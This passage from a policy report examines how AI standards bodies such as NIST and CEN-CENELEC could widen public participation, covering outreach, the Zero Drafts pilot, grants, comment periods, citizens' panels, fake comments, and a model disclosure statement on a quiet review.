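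Claims made to the government can cost more. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Its contracts required it to follow a NIST security standard. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. The Department of Justice could rely on a contract that made the standard binding and a scoring method that produced a number. A vendor that tells private customers it is "aligned" with the AI RMF has usually given them neither a binding commitment to follow the framework nor a numerical score.

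In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans outright any false claim that a public or private body has approved a product. It protects consumers, so it would rarely cover software that helps other companies comply with the law. A separate directive protects business customers from misleading advertising, but it applies a more general test.

There seems to be no case on record against a company over an OLIR listing, or over a bare claim of alignment with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Vaguer claims are harder to prosecute. A regulator can show that a certificate doesn't exist or that a mapping was still a draft, but to prove that a product is not "aligned", it would first have to establish what customers understood the word to mean.

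## How standards bodies can reach people who do not comment

Noble Digital could advertise its mappings as "federally screened" partly because outsiders can't see whether anyone reviewed them. A standards body can try to get replies from people who usually stay silent, and it can report plainly when a review still draws few or no comments. Reporting this takes little effort, but getting more replies takes money or time. There is also little evidence on what works, because bodies that try a new method seldom compare who replied before and after.

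### Outreach before drafting

In *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies to involve the public as early as they can, ideally while they are still deciding which problems to tackle. Agencies can publish a request for information, as NIST did for the AI RMF, or hold meetings where people with different interests respond to each other. ACUS warned that a notice in the Federal Register may reach only people who were likely to take part anyway. It therefore also recommended targeted outreach, in which an agency identifies affected people who will probably be missing, contacts them, and explains the issue in language they can understand.

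Publishing a notice may not be enough to reach people who want to comment. *Regulatory Engagement is Due for an Upgrade* (2022), written by staff of the legal organisation Democracy Forward for The Regulatory Review, describes a group of civic engineers who wanted to answer a request for information but wrongly concluded that the agency had never issued it. The notice was in the Federal Register. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service revised its permits for disturbing eagle nests, it wrote directly to Tribes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Robust Public Participation Makes for Better Regulations*. A standards body with a draft on hiring software could likewise write to unions, disability organisations and job centres. That takes a few days of staff time and an up-to-date contact list.

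Most agencies' outreach is less systematic. *Democratizing Rule Development*, by Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, draws on interviews with dozens of officials and finds plenty of early outreach. Most of it, however, was improvised and open to anyone who chose to attend, which does little to reach people who don't take part. Putting the process online hasn't solved this either.

There is better evidence that newcomers have something to add once they get help. Researchers at Cornell University worked with US agencies on Regulation Room, a website that helped the public discuss five proposed rules. One of them, on mortgages, was 773 manuscript pages long. Borrowers described lenders who had refused to restructure their loans because of a miscalculated home value. Unlike the proposal, the final rule required lenders to disclose the calculation, though other commenters may have asked for the same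 thing.

Another of the rules concerned airport check-in kiosks. Prominent disability organisations wanted the machines made accessible, but some travellers with disabilities wanted more human help and feared that airlines would cut staff. An agency that had heard only from the organisations would have missed that disagreement. But this kind of support is labour-intensive, and the Administrative Conference accepted that many narrow rules don't justify it.

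Outreach policies can also disappear quickly. In April 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to seek input from affected communities, including underserved ones, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Holm and Goodwin, *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, 2025).

### NIST's Zero Drafts pilot

NIST is now trying early outreach on AI standards. Under its Zero Drafts pilot, announced in March 2025, NIST writes a preliminary standard with public input and hands it to a standards committee to finish. People had told the agency that AI standards must be developed faster and with a wider range of expertise, which is hard to do at once. NIST offered four topics and chose two: documentation of AI datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems.

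For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects input, then publishes a draft and revises it. People can email their views or give them aloud at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations. The sessions could help people who would never write a formal comment, but the groups with the least money are the least likely to organise them. The pilot is still much easier to take part in than an ISO committee, because the drafts are free and a patients' group can write to NIST without going through a national body.

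NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) on documentation invited input until 17 October 2025. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and was open for comment until 16 September. NIST may still use later input in its contributions to the formal standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

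The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and the software industry group BSA (2025) are among the commenters who have published their replies to the documentation outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a digital rights group, also replied. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) replied to the testing outline on behalf of a coalition of more than 240 national organisations. In *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI*, it praised NIST for broadening participation but called for mandatory testing for bias and continual engagement with affected communities.

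The Leadership Conference's reply to the pilot looks like progress, because NIST's list of commenters on AI 100-5 included no civil rights groups. However, a testing standard matters more directly to such groups than AI 100-5, which was a plan for international engagement. The Leadership Conference is also an organised group whose technology centre regularly comments on federal AI policy, so its reply does not show that the pilot reached people who had never commented before.

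A reader can partly trace what happened to the comments on documentation. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems. The July draft covers only datasets and models, and Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practice for whole systems is less mature. BSA asked for protection of proprietary information, and the draft treats that as one of the outcomes a company should weigh. The draft does not link its passages to comments, so a reader cannot tell whether BSA's request led to this. The foreword credits "many stakeholders, most notably from industry" with making the case for a standard but does not give the number of replies to the outline.

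It is too early to know whether the pilot works, and *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz's slides for a standards meeting, presents this as an open question. The first public draft took 16 months. NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. The text can still change there, and NIST will be one of many participants. A group that wins a clause in the zero draft may therefore have to defend it again in a process that is much harder for outsiders to join.

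### Paying groups to take part

The EU pays the four organisations that can file formal opinions on European drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave their average yearly grants, which cover all their standards work, not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
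| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The four groups together receive about €4.2 million a year. The money pays for activities such as technical work, policy work and publicity, and the Commission reports that it mostly offsets the cost of taking part. Funding rose between 2015 and 2023, and the groups became more active in technical committees. This is probably the best evidence that any measure in this section widens participation, although the EU was also passing more laws that rely on standards, which gave the groups more reason to take part.

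The Commission acknowledges that, even with the grants, the groups struggle with long procedures, too few people who know standards work, and uneven participation at national level. Grants also favour established organisations, and as the airport kiosk case showed, a funded organisation may not share the views of everyone it represents.

JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group costs much less. SBS and ETUC proposed it, and the committee set it up in January 2023. It meets monthly, now with ANEC as co-chair, and a few industry representatives attend. By early 2026 it had helped produce ten issues of ETUC's newsletter. The newsletter is useful, but there is no public data on how many of its subscribers went on to comment.

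After surveying the committee's experts, the group proposed ways to make the work more inclusive. The proposals are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so the people they are meant to help can't read them. Publishing them would cost almost nothing. The Ombudswoman has encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

### Longer periods and free drafts

The evidence for the most obvious remedy, giving people more time, is weak. In *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference, Balla (2011) measured 703 US comment periods from 2010. They averaged 39 days, with a median of 32, and about a tenth lasted two weeks or less. Balla advised against a required minimum, partly because the experts he interviewed didn't think short periods did much harm. But, as he acknowledged, none of the 15 spoke for regulated companies or for health, safety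 or environmental advocates.

NIST (2026) is currently accepting comments for 39 days, from 9 November to 18 December, on a draft about attacks on AI systems. That matches Balla's average. A security firm can probably respond in that time, but a charity whose board meets every two months can't. More time helps people who know about a draft and are still preparing a reply, but not those who haven't heard of it. Most of the comments on AI 100-5 arrived on the last day, so an extension would probably benefit some people who would have commented anyway.

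A reply period, in which people can respond to comments already filed, may be a better use of a few extra weeks. Balla described a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on fees that drew nine comments and five replies. One man complained that the fees favoured larger radio and television stations, and another wrote in to agree. Commission officials also thought that commenters exaggerated less when others could answer them. Few agencies use reply periods, mainly because they take time.

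Free access to drafts removes a different barrier. A European or ISO draft can cost more than a small group will pay to find out whether the text concerns it, although some national bodies, such as DIN, also let people read drafts online. CEN's members earn income from selling standards, so giving them all away would put that income at risk. ETSI, another European standards organisation, gives its finished standards away and relies mainly on membership fees, but a national body could not switch to that model quickly. Making only the drafts free would put less income at risk, since most customers need the final text.

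Nobody seems to have measured how much free access to drafts increases replies from small organisations. A national body could find out fairly easily by publishing every other draft free of charge and comparing the responses.

### Panels of randomly chosen citizens

A citizens' panel starts from a random sample, while the other measures depend on people coming forward. Organisers send invitations to thousands of addresses, then choose among those who accept so that the panel matches the population in age, education and region. Members hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue over several weekends and write recommendations.

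Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament in 2020, wrote to 30,000 addresses. About 1,750 people responded and 108 took part, at a cost of £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. Some 94 percent of the invitations drew no reply, so panels face silence too. But the organisers knew whom they had invited and could correct for some of the gaps, which is not possible in a comment period. For example, they balanced the panel by how worried people were about climate change, so that it did not consist only of enthusiasts.

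Belgium also held a panel on AI during its 2024 EU presidency, bringing together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends. No AI standards body seems to have used a panel for a draft, and most clauses wouldn't suit one. A panel can't sensibly settle how to log events in a neural network, but if asked before the committee writes the clause, it could say when a person should review an automated refusal, or how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable. The body would also have to avoid presenting a panel's approval of one answer as approval of the whole standard.

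### The cost in time

The main argument against these measures is that they take time, and the AI Act standards are already late. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

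Delay also hurts the people whom wider participation is supposed to help. A job applicant gains nothing from an inclusive standard on bias until the duty it supports takes effect. CEN and CENELEC responded to the pressure by shortening the approval process.

Some of these measures would cause little or no delay. The amendment postponed the earlier deadline by 16 months. Four more weeks of public enquiry would use about 6 percent of that, though the usable time is shorter because companies need the final text well before the deadline. Letters to affected groups, grants and citizens' panels need not delay anything if they run while the committee is drafting. JTC 21 has existed since 2021, long enough to have held several panels. Repeating a vote or reopening a finished text would cause much more delay, which is a reason to hear objections early.

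### When a docket is too loud

More comments can also mislead. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord found that mass campaigns concentrate on a few policies chosen by large advocacy groups. Holm and Goodwin found that in energy and environmental rulemakings, individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information about their own situation, while organised interests sent enormous submissions that seemed designed for later lawsuits. An agency could receive thousands of letters from citizens and still learn very little about the people who sent them.

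Some of the people who appear to comment may not exist. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and one college student filed over 7.7 million on the other side.

Language models make fake comments harder to spot. In 2019 the Harvard student Max Weiss sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments, and when Weiss asked people to tell them from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments. Current models write far better than the one Weiss used.

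In the July zero draft, NIST asks commenters who use an AI assistant to disclose it and to make sure their comments capture real-world experience. The request is sensible, but it relies on honesty. A ban would be worse, because an assistant that explains a draft and helps write the reply could remove much of the work that now keeps a small charity from commenting.

A standards body can limit the damage from fake and duplicate comments by counting distinct points instead of treating comments as votes, and by separately counting the organisations it has confirmed to be real. 10,000 copies of one letter then add one point. It can also email a sample of commenters to ask whether they submitted the comments, as GAO did. Stricter identity checks would stop more fakes but deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees who criticise their own company's system.

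### Reporting a quiet review

Even a body that does all this will receive few replies to some reviews, and it should then publish enough for an outsider to interpret the result. Balla recommended that agencies state the exact number of comments, and the Administrative Conference advised them to explain how early input shaped the proposal. The standards body should also list whom it notified, because 9 replies from 12 invitations and 9 from 2,000 are very different results. It should identify the affected groups that did not reply, describe what changed in the text, and state what the result does not show.

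The most useful addition would be a few phone calls to organisations that did not comment. Survey researchers routinely follow up with people who don't answer, and a standards body could call ten organisations in an afternoon or two to get some direct evidence of why they were silent.

A standards body may worry that reporting who did not comment will make its work look weak, or will seem to blame the groups it names. It can avoid seeming to blame them by reporting types of organisation instead of names. The worry about looking weak is harder to address, because a body that reports who did not comment will look worse than one that hides this, at least until customers and lawmakers start to ask all standards bodies for the same information.

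A short statement could read as follows. The office, the guide and all the numbers are invented.

> **Public review of the draft guide on AI in hiring (invented example).** The draft was free to read during the 60-day review, from 2 March to 1 May 2027. We emailed 214 organisations: 120 companies and trade associations, 38 trade unions, 31 disability and civil rights groups, and 25 universities. Nine replied: seven companies or trade associations, one university and one disability group. No trade union replied, and we heard from no job applicants. Our previous ten drafts drew between 4 and 31 replies. We phoned ten of the unions. Six had not seen our email, three had no time to read the draft, and one had no objection. Of the 23 separate points in the replies, we accepted 8, rejected 11 and held 4 for the next edition. The main change is that a person must now review any automated rejection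 if the applicant asks. All replies and our answers are on our website. This review does not show that workers or job applicants agree with the guide. We do not count a missing reply as approval, and nobody should describe the guide as endorsed by the groups we contacted.

About 6 percent of the companies and trade associations replied. If each of the 38 unions had been just as likely to reply, independently of the others, there would have been about a 10 percent chance of hearing from none of them. The missing replies alone are therefore weak evidence about the unions. The ten phone calls are more informative, because only one of the ten unions called had read the draft and was content with it.
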